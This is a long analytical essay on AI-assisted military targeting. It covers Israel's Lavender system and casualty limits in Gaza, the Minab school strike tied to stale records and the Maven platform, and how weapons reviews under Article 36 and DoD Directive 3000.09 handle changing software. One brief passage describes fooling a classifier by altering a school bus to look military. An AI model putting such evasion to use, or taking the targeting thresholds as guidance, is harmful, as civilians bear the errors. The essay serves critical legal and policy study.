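Israel launched its campaign in Gaza after fighters led by Hamas, the armed group that governed the territory, killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023. The Israeli army acknowledges using the Gospel, a system that mainly proposes buildings and other structures to attack. In a November 2023 statement, the army described software that extracts intelligence quickly and gives an analyst a recommendation, which the analyst compares with their own identification.

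Lavender is a system that proposes people as targets. Most public knowledge of it comes from the journalist Yuval Abraham's *Lavender* (2024), published by +972 Magazine and Local Call and based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said the system gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller group. It learned from data on known members and looked for people with similar features, such as shared WhatsApp groups and frequent changes of phone and address. At its peak, they said, it marked about 37,000 people as suspected fighters.

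One officer who had worked with the system's developers said the training data included employees of Gaza's internal security ministry, whom he did not consider fighters. Another said the number of names kept changing because it depended on where the army set the threshold for membership.

The officers said the army approved the list for general use about two weeks into the war, after staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90 per cent were right. If the same rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people on the list were not fighters. Those wrongly listed included relatives of fighters, people with the same name as a fighter, and people who had been given a fighter's old phone.

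Officers reported spending about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. One called himself a "stamp of approval". At that speed, one reviewer could get through the whole list in about 206 hours, and 20 reviewers could finish it in just over ten hours. At half an hour per name, the same 20 people would have needed about three months of ten-hour days.

Another program, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked man entered his family's home, where the officers said fighters were easier to find. They also said the army often used unguided bombs on junior fighters to save its expensive bombs, and that an unguided bomb could bring down a whole building. Sometimes the man had left before the bomb fell.

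The army rejects much of this. It told The Guardian in April 2024 that it used no AI system to identify terrorists or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine every target independently. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a database can hold scores and an analyst can formally examine a name in 20 seconds. They conflict on whether the software predicted membership and whether the checks were real. Records of how long officers kept each file open and how often they rejected a name could settle the second question.

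### How many deaths the army allowed

The limits on civilian deaths are better established than the workings of Lavender, because a separate investigation found similar numbers. The New York Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials and reviewed dozens of military records. It reported in December 2024 that an order issued on the first day of the war let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk. These included strikes on fighters too junior to have been a priority in earlier wars.

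| Target | Civilian deaths that officers could accept in one strike |
|---|---|
| Most targets in earlier conflicts | Often none, sometimes five, rarely ten or more |
| Low-ranking fighter, from 7 October 2023 | 15 to 20 according to Abraham's sources, up to 20 according to The New York Times |
| Low-ranking fighter who posed no imminent threat, from November 2023 | About half the earlier limit |
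| Senior commander | More than 100 on a few occasions, according to both |
| Ayman Nofal, a brigade commander killed in October 2023 | About 300, according to one of Abraham's sources |

Like the American casualty cut-off, these limits determined who could approve a strike, not whether it was proportionate. They also did not cap total civilian deaths. A limit of 20 per target, applied to a list of 37,000 names, would have permitted 740,000 civilian deaths, about a third of Gaza's population, though the army came nowhere near that number. According to The New York Times, an order of 8 October did set a daily limit, allowing strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day, but commanders dropped it two days later.

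The estimates that officers compared with these limits were unreliable. Both investigations describe a simple model that took the number of people who had lived in a building and reduced it in proportion to the fall in phone activity in the neighbourhood. Suppose 40 people lived in a block before the war and three-quarters of the phones nearby have gone. The model estimates that ten people remain, well below the limit. If the families who stayed have taken in 30 displaced relatives, the real number is still 40. People fleeing bombardment tend to gather in the remaining homes, so the model was likely to be wrong where many people were sheltering.

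The army acknowledged to The New York Times that its rules had changed after 7 October, but said that its forces had always used lawful means and methods and faced an enemy who hid among civilians. The army was defending the limits as lawful more than denying that they existed.

Later findings are mainly about outcomes. In August 2025, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that an Israeli military intelligence database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead in May that year. Gaza's health ministry, which does not separate fighters from civilians, had counted about 53,000 deaths by then. On these figures, named fighters were 17 per cent of the dead. The true share of fighters is probably higher, because the army will have killed some it never identified. If it killed 5,000 unidentified fighters, the share would be 26 per cent. The army said the published figures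 were incorrect. In January 2026, Israeli media reported that military officials now accepted a total of roughly 70,000 deaths, close to the ministry's count, though a spokesman said this was not official data.

The same outlets reported in August 2025 that Israeli military intelligence stored vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers, and that officers used the recordings to prepare air strikes. Microsoft reviewed the claims, found evidence for parts of the report, and in September cut off some services to a unit of the Israeli defence ministry.

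None of these totals can separate the effect of Lavender from the effects of the limits, the bombs or the way Hamas fought. Even if Lavender's list had been perfectly accurate, many civilians would still have died under a limit of 20 civilian deaths per fighter.

### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel began their war on Iran on 28 February 2026. That morning, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. The school was next to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. Counts of the dead differ.

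| Who counted | Deaths in Minab |
|---|---|
| Minab's prosecutor | 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers |
| Independent investigators | 157, including 123 children |
| Airwars | At least 157, the vast majority children |
| Iranian state media | 168, most of them children |
| UN fact-finding mission | About 156 (at least 178 in two strikes, 22 of them elsewhere) |

The first two figures come from Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026). Airwars (2026) also recorded at least 95 wounded. The last two figures come from the Associated Press article *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The article also covers the mission's second case, a strike the same day on a sports complex and homes in Lamerd. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the region, denies responsibility for the Lamerd strike.

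The US government has been less clear about Minab. President Trump first claimed that Iran had hit the school. Three current and former defence officials disputed this to The Intercept (2026), and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declined to support it. On 11 March, The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* (2026) reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. In May, CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress that the attack "correlated" with an American strike. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reported that he also said the full inquiry was nearly finished. An unnamed official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck.

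The Pentagon has not released the inquiry. The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation from September 2026, drawing on officials who took part. Erfan (2026) summarises the Bloomberg investigation in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, which is openly hostile to the Trump administration.

### A target record years out of date

The school stood on land that had once been part of the Guard's compound. A Washington Post analysis of satellite images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016, and that an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. Bloomberg reported that an image from 2018 showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.

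The main American intelligence database still listed the site as a military facility. Bloomberg's sources said that one analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to it. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), drawing on the same investigation, reports that the observation never reached the database used for targeting. The Defense Intelligence Agency runs both the old database and its delayed replacement. According to The Decoder, when Bloomberg asked about flaws in the databases, a spokesperson pointed to the thorough work of the analysts assigned to them.

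The UN mission concluded that the missiles hit the building they were aimed at, and that the damage was not caused by a stray missile or a side effect of the attack on the base. Better guidance would therefore have made no difference. The collateral damage estimate might not have helped either, because it leaves out people in a misidentified building. But staff normally have to check a target's surroundings on recent images, and anyone who did so for the base next door would have had a school playground in view.

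Senior commanders may have been warned before the strike on the school in Minab. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform repeatedly displayed alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency" (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). A CNN report carried by Egypt Independent adds that the commanders were rushing to provide targets at the start of the war and approved strikes despite the warnings, including the one on the school.

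### Who or what decided?

CENTCOM prepared the Iran campaign with the Maven Smart System, which brings intelligence from many sources together on one screen. The system came out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme founded in 2017. Google left the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over as the main industry partner, according to CSIS. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said Maven helped to identify the most important targets in Iran and choose weapons for them. The press also covered Anthropic's chatbot Claude, but Defense One (2026) pointed out that Claude was only one part of Maven.

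According to Bloomberg, Maven's contribution was to speed up the work. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and staff used Maven to build and vet lists in minutes instead of hours. Some of them expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that nothing showed its software was at fault.

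Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites unnamed sources who said that people made the error. The military experts it quotes thought the compound had probably been on a CENTCOM target list that the United States had built up over decades and military lawyers had examined. People would normally review the targets again 24 to 48 hours before an attack. If they noticed anything odd, they could ask for image-comparison software to look for changes at the site. Nobody has established whether they did so here.

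Both accounts could be true, although they seem to disagree about whether anyone was warned. Commanders may have overridden an alert from the platform that the record was ten years old, while staff assumed that Maven would detect that the building was now a school. If so, each group relied on a check that was not happening. This is an inference from incomplete reports, and the inquiry may contradict it.

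Investigators list reliance on AI as one of several causes, so the headline that the Pentagon "blames AI" overstates their findings. The evidence also does not support the claim that Maven misclassified the school at Minab as a barracks, because the false classification was in the database before the software was involved. Air Force Times repeats Pentagon figures, published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time and human analysts 84 per cent. Those figures are old, and they measure image recognition rather than the accuracy of database entries.

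*When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026), a legal analysis for the website Just Security, suggests that a system that takes in old target codes without checking them may give an existing error "a false aura of analytical confidence", though it does not create the error. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI amplifies failures that armed forces already have. Both fit the experiments on automation bias in the previous section, in which people trusted advice most readily when they could not check it. Both analyses were written without access to what the staff saw on their screens.

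Witnesses told a congressional hearing on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

### The people who were no longer there

The Pentagon has employed specialists to help commanders foresee and reduce civilian harm. Under Hegseth it cut their number by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20, and no such specialist reviewed the Minab site before the strike, according to Bloomberg's sources. The best-documented cut was at CENTCOM. Its team of ten was down to one person by Cooper's own account, The Intercept (2026) reported in July. ProPublica, however, found that CENTCOM had refilled "a handful" of the posts to help with the Iran campaign.

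Another office, set up to oversee the responsible use of AI, was also understaffed. In February 2026, the month of the strike, it had filled three of its ten authorised posts, according to a government audit reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

It is unclear whether a full team would have saved the school. Current and former members told ProPublica that nobody can know whether a stronger team would have prevented civilian deaths in Iran. Ten people could not have examined 1,000 targets closely in a day, but they could have done so over several months, and schools on old military land would have been an obvious place to start. The analyst from 2019 might also have been able to call them.

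### Mistake, dereliction or war crime?

Orenstein treats the strike as a failure in target development, the stage at which staff must confirm that an object is currently a lawful target. On its face, an attack directed at a civilian building violates the duty of distinction. The United States accepts a good-faith belief that the target is lawful as a defence, but only if that belief is reasonable. Failing to check the building's current use would be a separate breach of the duty to take precautions. Human Rights Watch reached the same conclusion about precautions in March (*Iran*, 2026).

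A war crime is harder to prove. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, prosecutors would have to show that someone intentionally attacked a civilian building. Orenstein argues that an error from an old database falls well short of that. The United States is also not a party to the treaty. He thinks a charge of dereliction of duty under American military law is more realistic, because it requires only that someone had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and neglected it. That charge applies only to people in uniform, not to civilian analysts or contractors. Prosecutors would also have to trace the failure to a particular person, which is difficult when one office kept the record, another built the list and a third approved it.

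In September the UN mission went further and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. According to the mission's report, as quoted in *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), an article on the anti-war site Antiwar.com, the failure to identify the school was "beyond mere negligence" and the United States acted wilfully, in the sense of recklessly. The missiles hit the building they were aimed at, but the mission considered the attack indiscriminate because the attackers had not properly found out what the building was.

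The two analyses differ mainly because Orenstein tests for intent and knowledge, while the mission tests for recklessness, on a standard of proof below that of a criminal trial. Orenstein also wrote in March, four months before CNN reported the bypassed alerts. He said that commanders were unlikely to be criminally responsible unless someone had specifically warned them of the misclassification. A warning that a record is old is less specific, but a commander who overrides it knows that the target might have changed, and knowingly taking that risk is close to recklessness in the legal sense. CNN's report therefore supports the mission's case more than it weakens Orenstein's.

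The White House dismissed the Human Rights Council, which created the mission, as unserious, and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. Neither the White House nor the State Department explained in its reply how the school became a target.

### What changed afterwards

After the strike, CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. Staff use more public information about civilian activity and have stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. *Palantir's New Pitch* (TIME, 2026) reported that by November the company was making civilian protection part of its sales pitch.

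These changes are sensible, and they show that the missing check was technically possible. But they leave the original fault in place, because Maven cannot correct the main database. An analyst could reject a target after a Maven alert and leave the old entry for the next analyst to find. Staff may also override more alerts if Maven produces more of them. If Maven flags 300 of 1,000 targets and only three of those flagged are schools or clinics, staff under pressure will learn that alerts are usually false.

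### Would stricter rules have helped?

In Gaza, the reported rule was so permissive that staff could have followed the limit of 20 exactly and still killed large numbers of civilians. At Minab, no published evidence suggests that the ROE allowed an attack on a school. The data were wrong, and the checks that should have caught the error failed. For each failure, an identifiable specification would have helped, but some of these specifications would have left the hardest part to a person.

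| Reported failure | Stricter specification | What a person would still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 civilian deaths for a junior fighter (Gaza) | A much lower limit, with a daily total | Whether each strike below the limit is proportionate |
| Casualty estimates from neighbourhood phone use (Gaza) | Recent observation of the building itself | How many people may be inside unseen |
| Twenty seconds per name (Gaza) | A minimum time and a written reason | Whether the evidence shows that this man is a fighter |
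| Old target record (Minab) | No strike on a fixed site unless someone has confirmed its use within a year | What the new images show |
| Bypassed alerts (Minab) | No override without a named officer and a reason | Whether the reason justifies the risk |

The age limit on records is the clearest case for programming a rule, because it needs only a date and a program can enforce it on 1,000 targets as easily as on one. It would have added only a modest amount of work. If 200 of the first day's targets had old records and each took half an hour to re-check, 20 analysts could have finished in five hours. Haste was a very poor reason to skip the check, because the school had been visible from space for about nine years and the United States chose the day the war began.

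The rule would have been of little use without someone looking at the new image. That person has to notice the football pitch, wonder why a barracks would have one, and have enough time and authority to delay the strike. One analyst apparently did notice in 2019 but had no way to change the record that everyone else used, so more time to doubt would not have been enough.

Lavender's list posed a different problem, because no visible feature, such as a playground, could show that a man on it was a civilian. Checking whether a man belongs to an armed group may take hours of listening to calls and comparing sources, and the answer may remain unclear. A higher score threshold would have removed some of the 3,700 or so errors, along with many real fighters. Only a slower review could have found the civilians who scored highly for innocent reasons, such as a man who had borrowed his cousin's phone.

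The public evidence does not show that either Lavender or Maven malfunctioned. According to the officers, Lavender performed about as well as the army had expected from its sample. Maven lacked a check that some of its users thought it had. That is a fault in design, training or both, and testers could have found it before the war by entering a known school under a military label and seeing whether anyone objected.

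Several facts about Minab would change this assessment, and only the Pentagon can supply them:

- whether the alerts reported by CNN appeared on this record, and who overrode them
- whether Maven ranked or recommended the site, or only displayed it
- how long each reviewer, including the military lawyer, spent on it and what images they saw
- how many casualties the staff estimated, and whether anyone had to approve the strike at a higher level
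- how many missiles hit the school, and whether anyone reassessed the target between them

The last point matters because Orenstein describes three strikes, while Bloomberg counts two missiles. By his account, parents were already getting calls that children had survived the first strike and were sheltering inside when the others hit. If staff could see the result of the first missile and had time to stop the rest, they had another chance to discover the mistake. Officials told Bloomberg that the inquiry's report had been nearly complete for months, but in September the Pentagon said the incident was still under investigation.

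## What does legal review examine, and can it keep up with software?

Testers could have discovered before the war with Iran that Maven did not flag old records, although some of its users assumed it would. States already have a procedure, called a weapons review, for examining military equipment before they use it. It works best for equipment that stays the same after approval, but a developer can retrain an image recogniser every week.

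### The duty in Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I (reproduced in the ICRC's casebook) requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether using it would break international law "in some or all circumstances". Some states negotiating the Protocol wanted an international body to assess new weapons. The proposal won little support, according to the Lieber Institute's *CyCon 2025 Series*, so each state reviews its own.

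Many states probably don't conduct the weapons reviews that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) notes that the Protocol has more than 170 parties, but that outsiders know of fewer than 20 countries that conduct reviews. Israel and the United States, which are not parties, review weapons as a matter of policy. A standing committee, a single official or even a commander in the field may conduct the review, and states usually keep the results secret.

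Reviewers first establish whether Article 36 applies. They then check whether a treaty specifically bans the weapon, as one does for chemical weapons, and whether a general rule prohibits it, such as the rule against causing unnecessary suffering. They consider the weapon's normal or expected use, so a rifle passes even though a soldier could murder a civilian with it. The legal review does not cover ethics, cost or military efficiency. *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand, 2006) explains that a state buying a weapon must conduct its own review rather than simply rely on the manufacturer or another state.

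Reviewers can also approve a weapon with conditions. In Buchan's example, they could allow an autonomous incendiary weapon to attack only structures and vehicles with nobody nearby.

Reviewers can find that the Mk-82 bomb is a lawful weapon without considering a particular target. The staff judge advocate who advises on a strike has to consider whether dropping one on the headquarters in Tripoli, at the planned time, would kill too many people.

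AI blurs this division of labour, because a program that selects targets does part of the work that the commander and the lawyer used to do. Vestner and Rossi, in *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, therefore argue that reviews of AI used in targeting must also cover the rules on attacks. Reviewers of an autonomous gun, unlike reviewers of a rifle, need to test whether it can recognise a soldier who is surrendering.

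### Two more approvals in Washington

*Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) distinguishes three American procedures that people often confuse. A law of war review, US policy since 1974, assesses whether forces could use a weapon lawfully. Testing establishes what the weapon can do. Directive 3000.09 adds a senior review of whether the weapon meets the Pentagon's policy on autonomy.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires a weapon that needs senior review to pass that review twice.

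| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | The under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, and the vice chairman |
| Human judgement | The design allows for it | Developers have demonstrated it with the actual controls, training and doctrine |
| Failures | The design makes them unlikely and limits their consequences | Safety features are in place, and someone monitors changes in surroundings, data and use |
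| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Testers have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, and developers have shown they can reprogram it quickly |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed the full review |

Three groups of weapons are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected
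- supervised autonomous weapons that defend occupied bases, crewed ships and vehicles, or uncrewed craft on operations, provided they attack objects and not people
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects

An operator can "select" a group of targets, but only a particular group. A missile launched at one formation of tanks can therefore be semi-autonomous, while one sent to search for any tank of a certain model is autonomous and needs senior review. Weapons exempt from senior review still go through testing and legal review.

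The directive requires "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as intended, and defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels". It gives no number for either. Engineers can measure how often a drone attacks the wrong lorry, but the officials who approve the weapon have to decide what error rate is acceptable.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) reports that a recent defence act requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver. Human Rights Watch calls the waiver a loophole and quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. That statement is old, but it suggests that the exemptions and definitions matter more than the list of checks. Tan wants the Pentagon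 to update those definitions without overhauling them.

### What a test result is worth

Armed forces already accept weapons whose behaviour they can predict only as a probability. One bomb in ten may land outside the circle analysts draw for its scatter, and nobody knows beforehand which one. But physics explains the scatter, so engineers can calculate how it will change with height or wind. They have no comparable theory for predicting how the errors of an image recogniser with millions of learned parameters will change with conditions.

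Buchan warns that if nobody can explain why a program distinguishes fighters from civilians so well in tests, its compliance with the law "may be more luck than judgement". That is too harsh if the test is large and varied, because a program that correctly sorts 10,000 vehicles it has never seen before isn't doing so by luck. But it may be succeeding for a reason that will not hold elsewhere. If every launcher in the test images stood on sand and every civilian lorry on tarmac, the program could get a perfect score by classifying the ground instead of the vehicles.

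A large number of test images can also mislead reviewers. Photographing ten lorries from 300 angles gives 3,000 images, but a program that mistakes water tankers for launchers will still pass if none of the ten is a water tanker. And an enemy can create cases that no tester thought of. Buchan mentions that someone could alter a school bus so that a program takes it for a military transport. This is why the directive calls for tests against adversaries who adapt and use realistic countermeasures.

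Buchan thinks that when experts cannot show that a system is predictable and secure, reviewers may have to restrict it to defensive use, stable surroundings or operation under direct human control. If none of these restrictions is enough, they should reject it.

### From the desert to the city

Suppose reviewers have approved a drone that finds and attacks rocket launchers in the desert without an operator approving each attack. It recognises 95 per cent of launchers and mistakes one civilian lorry in 1,000 for a launcher. In the desert it meets five civilian lorries for every launcher.

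A commander now wants to use the drone over a city, where it would encounter 200 civilian lorries for every launcher. In tests there, the approved version mistakes one lorry in 100 for a launcher, because cranes and water tankers look like launchers from above. The developers retrain it on city images and reduce this to one in 500. The table assumes that the drone always finds 95 of every 100 launchers.

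| Version and place | Lorries wrongly marked per 100 launchers met | Share of marked vehicles that are civilian |
|---|---|---|
| Approved version, desert | 0.5 | 0.5% |
| Approved version, city, if its error rate had not changed | 20 | 17% |
| Approved version, city, as tested | 200 | 68% |
| Retrained version, city | 40 | 30% |

The move to the city should trigger a new review even if the code stays the same. With the same error rate, the share of marked vehicles that are civilian would rise from 0.5 to 17 per cent because a city has more lorries. The directive requires a new senior review if a weapon's intended surroundings, missions, targets, algorithms or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those that officials approved.

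Retraining alone should always trigger new tests because, as Wood and Hamilton point out, even small changes to the training data can alter a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to trace. It need not always trigger a full legal review. If the retrained drone stayed in the desert and performed at least as well on new images from there, a lawyer could quickly confirm that it still met the conditions of its approval. But if the developers had trained it to attack pick-up trucks as well as launchers, it would need a full review wherever it flew.

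A developer could truthfully report that the retrained version makes 80 per cent fewer errors in the city than the old one, but it is still far from good enough. To match the desert figure of 0.5 per cent, it would have to misidentify no more than one civilian lorry in 40,000. To be 95 per cent confident of that, testers would need to show it about 120,000 different civilian lorries without a single error. At 2,000 lorries a day, the test would take 60 days, and developers who retrained the program every week would have produced eight newer versions by then.

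Reviewers could approve a narrower use in the meantime. They might require an operator to select each target, which would make the drone semi-autonomous. Or they might allow it to attack by itself only along a closed road at night, where it would meet five civilian lorries for every launcher, the same ratio as in the desert. If its error rate were the same in the dark, about 1 per cent of the vehicles it marked there would be civilian. Someone would have to test the error rate at night, because that is another new environment.

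This kind of move is a realistic concern, because the ICRC (2026) warns that the limits on where forces may use autonomous weapons, and against which targets, are loosening.

### Updates and learning in the field

Lawyers disagree about how often to repeat a review. Buchan thinks Article 36 requires a new one only after a "material" change, such as converting software that defends a state's own network into software that attacks an enemy's, but not making a drone lighter to save fuel. A change in the law also counts, so every state that joined a treaty on autonomous weapons would have to review its existing ones again. Australia, by contrast, plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service lives.

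The American directive is somewhere in between. After a weapon's first operational tests, further changes require tests to confirm that critical safety features still work, but only a substantial difference requires another senior review. This is a reasonable way to save reviewers' time, as long as testers compare each version with the last one officials approved. If they compare it only with the previous version, and accept a 5 per cent rise in the error rate each time, 20 updates can make the error rate more than two and a half times as high without any single change looking substantial.

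Cyber weapons are a useful precedent for AI because they too can change after a review. In *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, Vestner and Borgesano (2025) draw on the experience of reviewing these weapons to work out which AI tools need scrutiny and when a learning system needs to be reviewed again. They also suggest borrowing assessment frameworks and toolkits from the cyber field.

Weapons that learn during a mission are harder to review. Lundgren and Wood think a weapon that can change its own program in real time almost certainly cannot undergo the testing that fielding requires. If a unit launched 12 identical drones and each learned from what it saw, the unit would get back 12 different weapons, all untested. The unit could instead keep the program fixed in flight and send the recordings to developers, who would retrain one version and have it tested before the next release. The drones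 would adapt more slowly, but testers and commanders would know which program they were running.

### Software that never fires a shot

Article 36 covers "means" of warfare as well as weapons. Buchan adopts a definition of means as equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. On this view, Lavender, the Gospel and "Where's Daddy?" all need review, even though people make the final decisions. Terrain maps and navigation software do not need review. Because "Where's Daddy?" tracks people to their homes, Buchan says its reviewers should warn commanders of the risk of excessive harm, require a careful casualty estimate before any attack and tell commanders to consider waiting or using a smaller bomb.

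American policy is narrower and requires legal review only of weapons and weapon systems. Software can be covered if it is an integral part of a weapon. The Netherlands and Switzerland, for example, would examine a targeting sensor together with its missile. But the Lieber Institute's *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict* notes that the Pentagon's law of war manual excludes some cyber tools. Directive 3000.09 also does not apply to systems that are not weapons. A program like Maven could therefore shape 1,000 strikes in a day without the weapons review that a new rifle cartridge must have.

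The limits of the broader definition are unclear. Commentators apply it to any surveillance system that collects and processes information for targeting, which might include the American intelligence database that listed the school in Minab as a military site. Including the database would be useful. Reviewers could not have checked every entry, but they could have asked what happens to old entries and how analysts correct them. The analyst who noticed the changes at the school in 2019 needed to know how to correct its entry.

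### Faster reviews and independent reviewers

Wood and Hamilton accept that reviews are too slow for software. Forces have good reason to retrain models on fresh data from the war they are fighting, and testing one version can take longer than building the next. A review that starts only when a weapon is ready leaves officials far behind the technology, and if it finds a defect, developers have to redo every version built on top of it. Wood and Hamilton think cutting red tape is necessary but cannot solve this problem by itself. They consider it unwise to cut corners on legal compliance, and they want officials to be careful about which rules they remove, since many that seem unnecessary exist because of past accidents, some of them deadly.

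One proposal is for the United States and its NATO allies to place legal and operational advisers inside defence companies. The companies could consult the advisers when they chose, but the advisers would have no oversight power. Review would then run alongside development, and the evidence gathered during that process would serve the legal review, the senior review and the testers.

In the drone example, an adviser could have asked in the first month whether anyone might send the drone to a city. The developers could then have started collecting pictures of water tankers while it was still easy to do so. That would have saved more time than rushing the legal review at the end.

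The voluntary arrangement makes the proposal attractive to companies, but it also means an adviser's silence proves nothing, because the company may never have asked about the city. An adviser who has spent two years helping to design a weapon is badly placed to judge it, so the military would need other people to sign the approval. It should also keep some test images secret from the company and its advisers, since a developer who has seen the test can train the program to pass it.

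Independent reviewers need staff and some protection from the people who want the weapon. In February 2025 Hegseth dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, and said he did not want military lawyers to be roadblocks. In May he ordered the Pentagon's operational test office cut to 46 people, about half its previous size. Under the directive, that office approves test plans for major weapons and decides which software changes need more testing, so its workload grows with every update. Law360's *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* reports that Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials in September 2026, concerned that the department had put adopting AI ahead of governing it.

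The dismissals did not change any legal duty, and no public evidence shows that they changed the result of a weapons review, though reviews are mostly secret and outsiders would be unlikely to find out. But a lawyer who has seen superiors lose their jobs has a reason to approve a doubtful weapon with a few conditions instead of refusing it. Smaller testing staffs create a separate problem, because even a lawyer willing to refuse needs test results to justify the refusal.

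The case for speed is strongest for defensive weapons, because a base under drone attack cannot wait two years for a better gun. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that a Pentagon memo in November aimed to shorten the approval process for weapons that shoot down drones. But supervised guns that defend bases against drones are already exempt from senior review, so their urgency is a poor argument for weakening the review of a drone that searches for targets in a city.

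### What the commander receives

A good legal review can certify that no rule bans a weapon outright and that a particular version stayed within a chosen error rate under the conditions tested, but not that a future attack will be lawful. That also depends on whether the expected harm is excessive and whether another precaution is feasible, which reviewers cannot judge until they know the facts of the attack.

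Reviewers can pass their findings on. Lawand's guide recommends writing the conditions of approval into the ROE or the weapon's operating procedures. Buchan imagines an autonomous vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes fighters from civilians well at low speed, on firm ground and in good weather, but much less well otherwise. The reviewers would give commanders a checklist of those conditions. Engineers could turn one item into a constraint by locking the gun above a certain speed, but someone at the scene would have to judge whether the ground was firm enough and whether the rain was heavy enough to matter.

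The directive requires commanders to use a weapon in a manner consistent with its testing and approval, which they can do only if they know what the testers found. A commander who is told only that the launcher-hunting drone "passed legal review" might send it over the city. Knowing that it was tested where lorries were rare would give the commander reason to check how many lorries are in the city first.

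## How could deliberation produce rules that engineers can use?

Reviewers can tell a commander how often a drone mistakes a lorry for a launcher in a city, but someone still has to decide what error rate is acceptable. People with different knowledge and interests have to argue about that, and their argument has to produce a rule that a programmer can enter and a tester can check. Researchers have proposed several ways to turn such arguments into rules, most of them untried in war.

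### Where settings could enter the ROE

Drafting ROE already works a little like this. Military lawyers do much of the preparation, according to the *Operational Law Handbook*, but they work with others. Roughly, political leaders decide what the operation is for, planners work out which permissions it needs, lawyers check the wording, and the highest authority approves the result. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want legal and policy advisers inside the planning teams, and say that finding the right advisers early is a key challenge.

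According to Small Wars Journal, however, commanders and staff on exercises constantly pass the rules of engagement to the legal adviser, who may know little about artillery or special operations. They could easily leave AI settings to an engineer in the same way. If the staff ask for a target list without specifying how certain each identification must be, the software will apply the developer's default threshold.

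One remedy is to treat the important settings as permissions. Planners who request a launcher-hunting drone could also request a range for its confidence threshold, say 0.95 to 0.99. The authority that approves the ROE would approve the range, and the commander would choose a value within it for each mission, after an engineer on the planning team had explained how each value affects the drone's errors. This could be done between the system's development and its use. Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues (2024), in *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles*, point out that users often have time to configure a system in that period. They think the debate neglects this step and that methods for it are lacking.

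Rules that engineers can use are harder to produce for a coalition than for a single state. When drafters began work on the Sanremo handbook, many people doubted that an international text on ROE was feasible. The International Institute of Humanitarian Law explains that states have different treaty obligations and different views on law, policy and the authority of commanders. Allies who share one targeting program may therefore need a separate setting for each country's forces.

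### A goal function set by society

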